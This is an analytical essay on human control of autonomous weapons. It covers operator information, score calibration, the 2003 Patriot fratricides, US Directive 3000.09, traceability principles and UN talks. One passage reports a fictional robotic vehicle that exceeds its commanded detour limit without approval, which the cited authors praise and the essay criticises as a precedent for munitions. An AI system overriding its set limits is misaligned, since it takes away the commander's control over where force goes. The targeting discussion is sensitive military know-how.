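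As Devitt acknowledges, there is plenty of evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways patients and doctors did not foresee. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. Restricting its functions helps, but the battlefield is still no more predictable than an illness.

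*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) bases its approach on mission command, a military practice in which commanders state the purpose and limits of a task and leave the method to subordinates. The paper argues that a commander must understand a machine's performance envelope before giving it a mission. It concedes that predicting everything the machine will do may be impossible, and calls for designers to build in suitable constraints instead.

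In one fictional example, a robotic vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to ask before making any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, the way around adds 7%, and the radio has no signal. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and it probably is when only a few minutes are at stake. It would be a dangerous precedent for the munition, because a weapon's limits have to hold especially when nobody can be reached. If the munition finds no guns in the permitted area and loses its radio link, it must not extend its search to the next village because the commander would presumably want it to find some.

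### Whether an envelope leaves too much unforeseen

Someone who accepts Roff and Moyes's second premise could say that signing a directive is merely pressing the button earlier. The commander doesn't know which vehicles the munitions will strike, and the tests may have missed whatever goes wrong.

Defenders of delegation can reply that artillery commanders don't know where each shell will land either. Probasco and colleagues compare this uncertainty to a coin toss. Someone who tosses a coin enough times will learn that it lands heads half the time, but still can't predict the next toss. The law requires reasonable expectations and feasible precautions, and a commander with sound error rates and a recent traffic count can satisfy both.

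The reply is only as reliable as the error rates, which may not hold in bad light, for a convoy of unusual trucks or against a clever enemy. The other limits are more dependable. Three munitions cannot strike more than three vehicles, and if a reliable fuel limit brings them down after 40 minutes, they cannot attack the evening traffic.

A commander can therefore ask what would happen if every alarm were false. In an area that civilians have left, the attacks would waste three munitions and burn some farm machinery, so it matters little that nobody foresaw the cause. On a road with 500 trucks, they could kill three drivers and anyone travelling with them. Failing to foresee the cause matters there, and the commander needs either much better evidence than an average error rate or an operator who can reliably stop each attack.

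## What an operator needs in order to judge one engagement

An operator can stop a mistaken attack only after recognising the mistake. To do so, the operator must decide whether this object is a lawful target now and whether the weapon is within its limits. The commander's figures show that about half the alarms in the busy area will be wrong, but they don't settle either question for a single alarm, which the operator may have only seconds to judge.

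When the munition reports a gun, the operator might have this information:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| What the model detected, and where | "Artillery", beside a barn, 300 metres inside the search area |
| How old the data are | A picture one second old, and a list of gun positions from six that morning |
| How far to trust the confidence score | A score of 0.90, and test results showing how often such scores are right |
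| Whether conditions match the operating envelope | Daylight and dry farmland, but more traffic than the commander expected |
| Independent evidence | A radar report of shells fired from the same field |
| How to stop the weapon | A working radio link, and seven seconds in which to abort the dive |

Only some of the information an operator needs belongs on the screen. The operator can't study test results in seven seconds, so they have to learn beforehand how far to trust the scores and which conditions cause mistakes. The age of the picture and the state of the radio link change during the mission, so the screen has to show them. If the link drops and the last picture stays up, it looks just like a live one. A truck doing 36 km/h travels ten metres for every second the picture is out of date.

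The operator also has to check what is near the target. If civilians are sheltering in a barn near the gun, the gun is still a military objective, but attacking it may be disproportionate. The model can report only artillery, trucks and empty ground, so it won't alert the operator to the civilians.

### What a score of 0.90 is worth

A score is calibrated if it equals the share of cases in which the model turns out to be right:

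P(artillery | score = s) = s

Testers can check whether the model's scores are reliable by grouping pictures with similar scores. Out of 200 pictures that score about 0.90 for artillery, about 180 should show artillery. If only 140 do, the model is overconfident, and a score of 0.90 means about a 70% chance that the picture shows artillery.

Developers can often reduce overconfidence without retraining the model. One way is to divide the last layer's raw numbers by a constant before turning them into shares. The picture described earlier had raw numbers of 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5, which gave artillery a share of 0.90. Dividing them by two lowers that share to about 0.68 and leaves artillery in first place. The developers choose the constant that makes the scores best fit a separate set of labelled pictures.

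A score calibrated on one mix of vehicles is wrong for another. Suppose the developers used equal numbers of guns and trucks. In that set, a score of 0.90 means nine guns for every truck. In a busy area with 100 trucks for every gun, the same score means nine guns for every 100 trucks, or about an 8% chance of a gun. A score of 0.99 means about 50%, and 0.999 means about 91%. A screen that rounded to whole percentages would show scores of 0.99 and 0.999 as 99% and 100%, hiding most of the difference.

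The 49% in the commander's calculation is an average over all alarms in the busy area, strong and weak. An alarm that barely passes the threshold deserves less trust than that average suggests. The software could correct the scores for local traffic if the commander's staff entered a recent count. A plainer display might show the operator that most similar alarms on similar roads have been triggered by trucks.

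### Evidence from a second source

Without other evidence, the operator should assume an alarm in the busy area has a 49% chance of being right.

The army also has a radar that tracks shells in flight and works out where they came from. Say it has recorded firing at the positions of 80% of the guns that set off alarms, and at the positions of 8% of the trucks. (A truck might have parked where a gun stood earlier.) A radar report is then ten times likelier for artillery than for a truck. The operator can multiply the odds by that ratio:

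(4.75 / 5) × (0.80 / 0.08) = 9.5

Odds of 9.5 to one are a probability of about 90%. If the radar has been working but has recorded nothing there, the probability of a gun falls to about 17%.

Even if 90% of such alarms are correct, one in ten is set off by a truck. Additional Protocol I doesn't set a percentage of certainty at which an operator may attack, so the commander should decide before the mission how much evidence an attack requires.

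The multiplication is valid only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. The radar must be no more likely to report gunfire from a truck that the camera mistook for a gun than from any other truck. That is plausible, because a pipe on a flatbed doesn't fire shells. A second camera with a model trained on the same pictures provides weaker evidence. It might correctly identify 80% of guns and mistake only 8% of all trucks for guns, but mistake 60% of the trucks that the first model got wrong. If it also reported a gun, the probability would rise from 49% to only about 56%.

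Evidence also loses value with age. Crews of self-propelled guns often drive off soon after firing to avoid return fire. Ten minutes later, the radar report might be only twice as likely if the vehicle is a gun as if it is a truck, which would put the probability of a gun at about 66%.

The saliency map described earlier, a heat map of the munition's picture, comes from the same pixels and the same model as the system's answer, so it is not a second source. An operator who sees a pipe highlighted and takes it as confirmation of a barrel is counting one piece of evidence twice. In some experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept a system's answer whether or not it was right.

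The map can still give the operator a reason for doubt. If it highlights the mud and very little of the vehicle, the high score is weak evidence of what the vehicle is. The operator should then call off the attack or look again from another angle. Testers could measure how useful this check is by comparing how often the map highlights the background in correct alarms and in false ones.

### What the Patriot crews were not told

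During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The software that classified the radar tracks followed written rules, so the failures did not come from an opaque model.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

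The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused more on generic threats than on the threats in Iraq or on spotting false alarms. They also lacked the wider picture of the airspace because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

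The crew needed to know how often friendly aircraft came down fast towards the radar. An engineer could have explained the classification completely and truthfully by telling them that the object was doing this, but that explanation would have made the wrong decision look better.

They also needed to know how strongly a missing reply suggested a missile rather than a friendly aircraft. As a hypothetical example, if friendly aircraft fail to reply once in 100 requests, silence is 100 times more likely from a missile than from a friendly aircraft, but only four times more likely if they fail once in four. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the identification system had performed poorly in training exercises before the war. The board also found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software.

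The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot battery shot down on 2 April after the system reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. The people involved needed to know what the system would do next, which depended on its settings rather than on how it classified objects.

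A Patriot crew that holds fire against a real missile may die, while an operator who wrongly calls off the munition usually loses only a chance to destroy a gun. That is a good reason to tell the operator to abort when in doubt, unless the gun is about to fire on somebody.

### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The main US policy on these matters is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The wording may have changed since the 2023 version described here, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including when decision-support software recommends the target.

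The 2023 version requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, "such as by clearly indicating what actions operators need to perform" and what the system will do. It also requires transparent feedback from the interface on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The corresponding clause of the earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), does not include the example about actions. The example fits the F/A-18 case well, since a display that followed it would have warned that raising the launchers to "ready" could lead to a launch.

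Under a separate heading, the directive requires designers to choose technology and data that "relevant personnel" can inspect, audit and explain. Scharre (2023) points out that this clause is new and connects it with deep learning, whose networks are often hard to explain. Read literally, the clause requires people who can explain the technology, but the directive doesn't define who is relevant. An army could perhaps comply by employing engineers who understand the model, even if the operator sees only the system's status.

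Leaving the rest to training would be sensible if training covered it. The armed services must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities and the tactics for using it. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. But the directive doesn't specifically require anyone to tell operators a false-alarm rate or whether the scores are calibrated, and operators probably can't understand the munition's limits without knowing the false-alarm rate.

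Ioana Puscas's 2022 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also treats interface design and training as conditions for human control. A clear display would not have helped the Patriot crew much if they had never practised with false alarms.

Before the forces field certain autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the interface and the training work. The munition would probably need this check, because it chooses its own targets and isn't purely defensive. Supervised weapons that protect a base against sudden missile attacks are generally exempt, but the rules on interfaces and training still apply to them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the check for urgent military need.

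The 2023 version of the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't cover decision-support software by itself. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. That would matter to an analyst who approves suspected gun positions at headquarters. The analyst faces many of the same questions as the munition's operator but usually has more time to answer them.

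Commentators have disagreed about how much definitions matter in the update. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for updating them. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued for building human control into the weapons themselves. The second proposal matters more to an operator, because redefining the munition won't give the operator more time to stop it.

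### Checking a target in seven seconds

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon's use of AI in targeting had already come under scrutiny after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report from ARI, argues that short decision times and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, turn supervision into rubber-stamping.

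The warning is convincing for the munition as described so far. The operator has seven seconds to act during the dive. If requesting and reading a radar report takes 20 seconds, the evidence that would raise the probability from 49% to 90%, or lower it to 17%, arrives after the explosion, so the operator has to decide from one picture and one score. A better explanation of the score would use up some of the seven seconds without adding the radar evidence.

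Adding operators would help only with workload. Suppose several munitions raise ten alarms in 40 minutes, and one operator needs 30 seconds to check each. The checks would take five minutes in total. But if the alarms come at random, about 12% will arrive less than 30 seconds after the previous one, and a convoy could set off several at once. A second operator could take the overlapping alarms, but would still have only seven seconds for each 30-second check.

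The designers could give the operator more time by making the munition circle after an alarm and dive only once the operator approves. A minute of circling is enough to ask for the radar report, look from another angle and check the barn. Requiring approval also means that the munition does not strike if the operator hesitates or the radio link breaks, whereas it would strike in both cases if the operator could only veto the attack.

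This has military disadvantages. The gun may drive away during that minute, the enemy may shoot the munition down, and where jamming is expected, munitions may rarely attack at all. A commander could accept the faster mode where there are no civilians and require approval near traffic. The directive allows either. It requires operators of supervised autonomous weapons to be able to intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", but doesn't set a minimum time.

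Extra time is useful only if operators use it to check something, rather than waiting a minute and then approving every alarm. A unit could find out whether operators are checking by repeating the developer's test with recorded false alarms during exercises, both in a quiet hour and near the end of a long shift. A record that someone pressed "approve" wouldn't show this, because they may have done so out of habit.

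### Judgment without an explanation

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people may responsibly use systems they don't fully understand if they have good judgment, a well-developed character and a minimum of knowledge about how the system functions. On their view, good operators can compensate for much of what they cannot know about a model.

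Wood and Rebera give the example of software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. The reviewer doesn't know why the software made the mistake and doesn't need to. If the same software controlled an autonomous weapon beyond radio range, nobody could prevent the attack. They accept that putting a person in or on the loop doesn't guarantee that the person can intervene. The person may misunderstand the system, be unable to monitor every step, or be too slow.

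The example works because the video clearly shows what the reviewer needs. Judgment can't supply a detail that the camera missed, such as whether the long object under a net is a pipe or a gun barrel. An experienced operator may be better at noticing that the picture is too poor to decide, which helps if the rule is to abort when in doubt.

Wood and Rebera also hold that human judgment goes beyond any rules a programmer could write. Otherwise, they suggest, somebody would probably have built it into the machine. That inference seems hasty, since developers leave out plenty of things they could include, such as a warning about traffic. More practically, they argue that a system may correctly identify a lawful target and still miss reasons not to attack it. In the case of the gun beside the occupied barn, for example, an operator with time to look around might notice the people.

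One proposal is to treat judgment as a finite resource, which would be a reason not to use it up on easy approvals. An operator who has confirmed 50 guns in empty fields may be slower to notice the first truck. People also make such mistakes without AI. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgment, and it opens with a US Army Ranger platoon 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan, which is a bad time to ask a person to verify a blurred picture.

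Wood (2026) proposes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people who work with opaque autonomous systems should at first see themselves as "handlers", much as they would with dogs. This is meant to make clear that the human is responsible for the outcome. A dog handler can't explain how a dog recognises explosives, but learns from practice when the dog's behaviour is a reliable sign and when the dog is tired or distracted.

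Wood separates two kinds of trust, following research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. Performance trust concerns whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A weapon might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without accounting for civilians nearby. Another might strike less often because its designers built in restraints, and so deserve more moral trust. The munition's operator therefore still needs to check the barn, even if the munition has a record of accurate strikes on guns.

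The comparison is less helpful for explaining how operators gain experience. A handler may work with one dog for years and quickly finds out whether it was right. The munition explodes on its first attack, and a retrained model may make different mistakes from the one the operator got used to. Operators would have to gain experience on recordings, with the same software version and the same seven seconds, and somebody would have to tell them afterwards which vehicles were trucks.

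## Traceability in defence AI policies and what it demands

An army can train operators on the right recordings only if it knows which version of the model their munitions carry. In defence policies, traceability covers this knowledge as well as records of training data and logs of attacks. Philosophers use a related term when they look for a person who can answer for what a machine did. A weapon can meet some of these demands without meeting all of them.

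### The American wording

The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, proposed in 2019 after a 15-month study that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under "traceable", the board's *AI Principles* called for an engineering discipline advanced enough that "technical experts" appropriately understand the technology, how developers build it and how the forces operate it. This discipline was to include auditable methods, data sources and design documents.

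The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020 and changed the wording. The final text, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, identifies "relevant personnel" as the people who need the understanding.

The board's wording would be satisfied if engineers understood the munition's recognition model. Under the adopted wording, the commander who sets the search area and the operator who can abort the dive also seem relevant. But neither the department nor the weapons directive defines "relevant", so the change allows a wider duty but doesn't require it.

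The 2020 text also changed what the principle applies to, which is less noticed but may matter as much. The board was describing the engineering discipline as a whole, which could be excellent even if one weapon was badly documented. The new wording applies to the capabilities that the department develops and deploys, so the badly documented weapon would itself be a breach. Neither version requires anyone to understand a particular output, such as one truck's score of 0.90.

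The same revision made the principle of reliability less specific. The board wanted developers to test each system within a well-defined "domain of use", but the department adopted well-defined "uses". Finding self-propelled guns is a use, and a description closer to a domain would add conditions such as daylight and dry farmland. Without those conditions, testers have no reason to treat dusk separately.

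The 2020 principle most likely still stands, but with weaker backing than it had in 2023. The Department of Defense page announcing it now has a banner that places the page in a historical collection and warns of outdated information, but this doesn't repeal the policy. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 gave the principle more force by requiring AI in weapons to be consistent with the five principles, though the rewrite that President Trump ordered in June 2026 may change that. A strategy memo that the defence secretary issued in January 2026 treats "responsible AI" largely as a matter of avoiding ideological "tuning" and suppliers' usage limits, but apparently doesn't cancel the principles.

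### What the allies wrote

NATO's AI principles, adopted in 2021, put "explainability and traceability" under one heading. AI applications are to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods, sources and procedures. NATO doesn't specify who must be able to understand the applications. Pairing the two terms also makes it easy to assume that a system's records are enough to explain it.

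In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence calls its version of the traceability principle "understanding". Relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems "and their outputs". Taken alone, the mention of outputs might require somebody to explain the 0.90. But the ministry acknowledges that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. It accepts an audit of either the system or its outputs, provided that the audit satisfies the people who are formally responsible, so a table of error rates could be enough.

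The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it isn't legally binding. It treats transparency and understanding separately, while the Pentagon's principle combines them. Methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be transparent to a state's "relevant defense personnel", who should be able to audit them. People who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limitations. This division is sensible, but it leaves out everyone who doesn't work for the state's own armed forces.

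| Text | Who should understand or audit | What they should understand or audit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Technical experts | Technology, development and operation |
| Pentagon, 2020 | Relevant personnel | Technology, development and operation |
| NATO, 2021 | Not stated | The application |
| Britain, 2022 | Relevant individuals | The system and its outputs |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Relevant defence personnel | Methods, data and documents |
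| Political Declaration, 2023 | Users and people who approve use | Capabilities and limitations |

### Three meanings of traceability

Suppose the munition has hit a civilian truck at dusk, and somebody asks whether the attack is traceable.

An engineer may take this as a question about the model's documented history, meaning whether the developer can show where the training pictures came from, who labelled them, and what design choices the team made and why. That history exists before any attack and is the same for every munition that carries the model. Much of it belongs in the reviewer's technical file.

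An officer is more likely to ask about the record of the outcome, which has to connect a particular impact to a software version, a threshold, a search area and the people who approved the launch. Even a developer with a complete history of every model it trained can't make that connection if nobody recorded which model was loaded at the time.

Philosophers ask about a person. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. One, "tracking", is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The other, "tracing", is that at least one person involved in its design or use

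- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

They adapt the idea from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible, because the crash traces back to an earlier decision to drink and drive.

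Complete records don't guarantee that such a person exists. Say the developer's engineer knew that the munition mistakes 6% of trucks for guns at dusk but didn't know that the army planned evening searches. The commander knew about the searches but had only been given the overall rate of 1%. Even with every document in place and every form signed, nobody was in a position to foresee what was likely to happen on that road, so the tracing condition fails.

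The condition is demanding because being "in a position to understand" is enough, so a commander who had the dusk figures on the desk but never opened the file can still be answerable. But it is also lenient, because only one such person is needed. An army could appoint an officer to read everything and accept the blame while the operators go on knowing very little. That would technically satisfy the condition without making the next truck driver any safer.

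American policy treats a similar idea under a different principle, "responsible". In a supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board argues that people can be held responsible only if they have appropriate information about the system's behaviour, relevant training and awareness of the situation. The board compares this to consent, which has to be voluntary, intentional and informed. It also observes that people often trace responsibility only "when it is too late", after something has gone wrong.

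### A traceable model that nobody can explain

Suppose the munition's developer has kept every training picture and label, the training program, the random numbers used as starting weights, and the exact processors the program ran on. An auditor repeats the training and gets exactly the same weights. The auditor then feeds in the last picture before the impact and gets the same 0.90 for artillery that the log recorded.

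The records are complete, so the auditor knows which data, version and threshold led to the attack and who approved each of them, but still doesn't know what about the truck raised the score. Repeating the training didn't answer that, because it only produced the same unlabelled numbers again.

Conversely, an engineer may have a convincing saliency map showing that a model responds to long horizontal shapes. If nobody recorded which of the model's four versions was in the munition, the map may describe the wrong version.

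The Defense Innovation Board recommended research into making AI systems reproducible and expected it to help with the "black box" problem. It can help indirectly, because an engineer who can repeat the training can also repeat it with one thing changed. Suppose the team suspects that 400 training pictures from a muddy lane raised the model's score for a truck. It trains ten models with those pictures and ten without, starting each from different random numbers. The first ten score the truck between 0.84 and 0.93, and the other ten between 0.41 and 0.62. The ranges don't overlap, so the pictures very probably raised the score.

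That is a partial explanation. The team needed good data records to get it, but somebody also had to suspect the lane and pay for 20 training runs.

### Turning the principle into engineering

The Pentagon has tried to turn its principles into procedures. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) assigned tasks to offices under six headings, including requirements validation. The L in SHIELD, the checklist in the Pentagon's 2023 toolkit, stands for "log for traceability". The toolkit is voluntary, so a programme can skip the log without breaking a rule.

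For the munition, the work would come in five parts.

**Data lineage.** Each training picture gets an identifier linked to a record of where and when it was taken, which sensor took it, who labelled it and any later editing. The Defense Innovation Board points to "datasheets for datasets", a form on which a dataset's creators record their assumptions, how they sampled, cleaned and labelled the data, its expiry date, and uses it was never meant for. With lineage, a team that discovers a careless labeller can find all of that person's pictures in minutes instead of rechecking the whole set.

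People enter version names like "version 3.2" by hand and can get them wrong. Engineers can instead identify a version by its hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file and that changes if any weight changes. The identifier has to cover the settings as well as the weights, because a weapon running the same model behaves differently at a threshold of 0.85 than at 0.95.

A requirements matrix is a table that links each requirement to the part of the design that meets it, the test that checked it and the person who accepted the result.

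| Requirement | Met by | Evidence | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate below 2% in daylight | Model weights and threshold of 0.85 | 250 trucks, none reported as guns | Test director |
| No attacks after sunset | Light sensor that blocks the dive | 60 dives attempted in the dark, all blocked | Safety officer |
| Operator can abort until three seconds before impact | Radio and flight software | 100 timed aborts | Chief engineer |

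In ordinary software, the second column can point to particular lines of code. The light sensor's rule might take ten lines, which a reviewer can read. No line of code contains the rule that the munition must not report trucks as guns, so the first row can point only to the weights, the data used to train them and a test.

The matrix is most useful when something changes. If the developer retrains the model, the evidence in the first row is no longer valid, and testers have to test the munition on trucks again. The evidence in the other two rows remains valid as long as nobody has changed the light sensor, the radio or the flight software.

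The munition has to transmit its records before it explodes, which limits what they can contain. A grey picture of 200 by 200 pixels takes 40,000 bytes at one byte per pixel. At ten pictures a second, a 40-minute search produces 960 megabytes. If the radio can carry 50,000 bytes a second, only one picture in eight gets through. The developer might have the munition send pictures at a low rate during the search and as many as it can around an alarm. The board foresaw this difficulty for small systems near the front line and suggested research on the trade-off between storage and later review. It also wanted records of who used a system and for what purpose, partly to discourage uses the designers never intended.

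**Named approvals.** A signature shows who accepted the munition for a mission, but not whether that person knew how it performs at dusk. The form should therefore record what information the signatory received, such as the error rates by light level, and the version those rates apply to. This doesn't prove that the signatory understood the table, but it establishes that they were in a position to. Of the five parts, this one does the most to meet the tracing condition and is probably the cheapest.

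### How far the principle should reach

Not every military system needs to meet all of these demands. In its supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board suggests that the level of explainability or assurance should depend on the mission, and that a system which puts no life, well-being or property at risk may need little or none. For example, a program that predicts how many spare tyres a depot will need does not need a requirements matrix. The board also wanted uses classified by risk so that the department could adopt mature, low-risk applications quickly.

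Some systems can't be traced completely. If a model keeps learning from live data, it may be impossible to reconstruct everything it has learned from. For such systems, the board proposes automated tests that use made-up cases and record the answers. Testers could show the model the same 500 recorded vehicles every Monday. They wouldn't know what it had learned during the week, but they would notice if it had begun to report tankers as guns.

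A further argument is about what the principle should demand, as opposed to where it applies. If traceability came to mean that people must be able to explain each output, developers might have to use simpler models that make more mistakes. Suppose a model that people can read detects 85% of guns and mistakes 3% of trucks for them, against 95% and 1% for the opaque one. On a road with 500 trucks, the readable model would raise 15 false alarms on average instead of five. The drivers would be worse off for the explanation. (This assumes that the 1% still holds on that road. If it doesn't, people may discover the fault sooner in the readable model.)

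Limiting the principle by risk works poorly when systems are put to uses their designers didn't plan. The board mentions the problem of "undeclared consumers", software engineers' term for other systems that use a program's output without its makers knowing. For example, a model that counts trucks to help engineers plan road repairs might seem harmless. If a headquarters feeds its counts into software that searches for guns two years later, there may be nobody who can say where the training pictures came from.

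The phrase "operating together" in the UN expert group's definition makes traceability harder. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" to describe the combination of parts. Sari's EJIL: Talk! post gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. The group's chair thought the new phrase meant the same, but Sari doubts it, because in a network the part that finds a target and the part that confirms it can change from one engagement to the next. A record of the outcome would then have to list the parts involved in that engagement.

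The best compromise is probably a small record for everything and a full record for anything that can influence targeting. For the truck counter, the small record would be a hash, a note on where the data came from and an owner's name. This record takes an afternoon to write when the model is new and may be impossible to reconstruct later.

### The trouble with "appropriate"

The word "appropriate" makes these principles easy to criticise. If relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding, and the department decides both who is relevant and what is appropriate, it is hard to imagine a weapon that the department would have to admit breached the principles. Someone senior could decide that an officer who knows only how to launch the munition has an appropriate understanding of it.

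In a 2016 statement reproduced by the Defense Innovation Board, the United States delegation defended the word "appropriate" in its phrase "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. The delegation told other governments that no single standard fits every weapon, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's functions, how operators interact with it, how near civilians are, how fast the situation may change and what the mission is. It added that technology will keep changing. The board applies the same reasoning to military AI in general.

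This is a good argument for having different standards for different weapons, but not a reason to leave the standard for a given weapon unwritten. The munition's programme office could specify that operators must show in a test that they recognise the three most common false alarms, that commanders must know the error rates for each light level, and that two named engineers must be able to retrain the model. Anyone checking the programme later could then find out whether it had met these requirements.

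The law of armed conflict also uses vague words. Attackers must take "feasible" precautions, and courts have convicted people under standards that depend on what was reasonable. Judges give these words meaning by applying them to cases. No court enforces the AI principles, breaching them carries no penalty, and the people who interpret them usually work for the department that wants the weapon. A reviewer with the power to reject a weapon would help more than more precise wording.

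### The UN text

Governments could supply what national principles lack by putting traceability into a treaty. In 2026, the convention's expert group came fairly close to agreeing on wording for it.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS contains neither "traceability" nor "explainability", but the group provisionally agreed on several related points. States must not use an autonomous weapon if they can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. They should use testing and training to ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, and should provide interfaces that people can understand. The draft requires states to investigate possible violations, but not to keep the records that an investigation would need. Another measure has states ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time learning,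 without human intervention. This would help with version control, because a weapon that changes its own limits during a mission has no fixed version to log.

In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, the Stop Killer Robots coalition welcomed these measures on interfaces, guidance and training because they contribute to users' "functional understanding", which it considers a key part of meaningful human control. Such understanding is close to what the tracing condition requires, and it doesn't depend on explaining individual outputs.

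By July, paragraph 39(c) of the draft explicitly required traceability and explainability. The ICRC urged states to keep the paragraph. In its view, the paragraph and the ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit together put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

The July wording was a draft and shouldn't be quoted as agreed law. The report that the group adopted on 4 September was weaker. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the adopted report heavily watered down. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) is milder, finding that the report doesn't fully reflect the progress made in the talks but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*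 (2026), more than 70 states were by then willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's work.

Other states wanted the text to commit them to as little as possible. According to the unofficial United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing law, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

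The Review Conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. According to the legal news site Jurist, the 128 parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Decisions require consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations, although a campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward".

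The mandate shrank on the last night. Løvold reports that at about two in the morning the text on the screen still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The experts can still write a rule requiring every autonomous weapon to carry a version identifier and leave a log, but any government can block it, and even if none does, it may end up as only advice.

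## What an investigator needs in order to reconstruct an incident

At 19:41 one evening, 24 minutes before sunset, a munition searching the quiet area for self-propelled guns hits a civilian truck and kills the driver. At dusk the false-alarm rate is 6%, which cuts the share of correct alarms there from about 96% to 80%, so a mistake was fairly likely. But an investigator can't determine from these percentages why the munition attacked this truck, or whether it was running the software that the testers had examined.

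An investigation may have to answer four questions, which need different evidence.

| Question | Evidence | Does it require a look inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Recorded pictures, scores, settings and commands; other sensors; witnesses | No |
| What caused it? | Replay, further tests, design documents, interviews | Sometimes, mostly for ideas about what to test |
| Who is answerable? | Each person's knowledge, orders and time to act | Rarely |
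| How can the army prevent a repeat? | Similar incidents, tests of the proposed remedy | It helps with repairing the model but not with restricting its use |

An investigator can run the frozen model on pictures and record the scores without examining its weights, so rerunning the model doesn't count as looking inside it.

### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches (the most serious violations) and to prosecute them or hand them over to another state. States must also suppress lesser violations, for example through disciplinary or administrative measures. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that the law doesn't prescribe how to investigate, so national practice varies widely.

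In 2019 Noam Lubell, Jelena Pejic and Claire Simmons published guidelines on investigating violations, with backing from the Geneva Academy and the ICRC. The guidelines call for independent, impartial, prompt and effective investigations. In an effective investigation, investigators use all feasible means to establish the facts. Where possible, the commander on the scene should preserve evidence, which for the munition could mean copying the ground station's memory before the next mission overwrites it.

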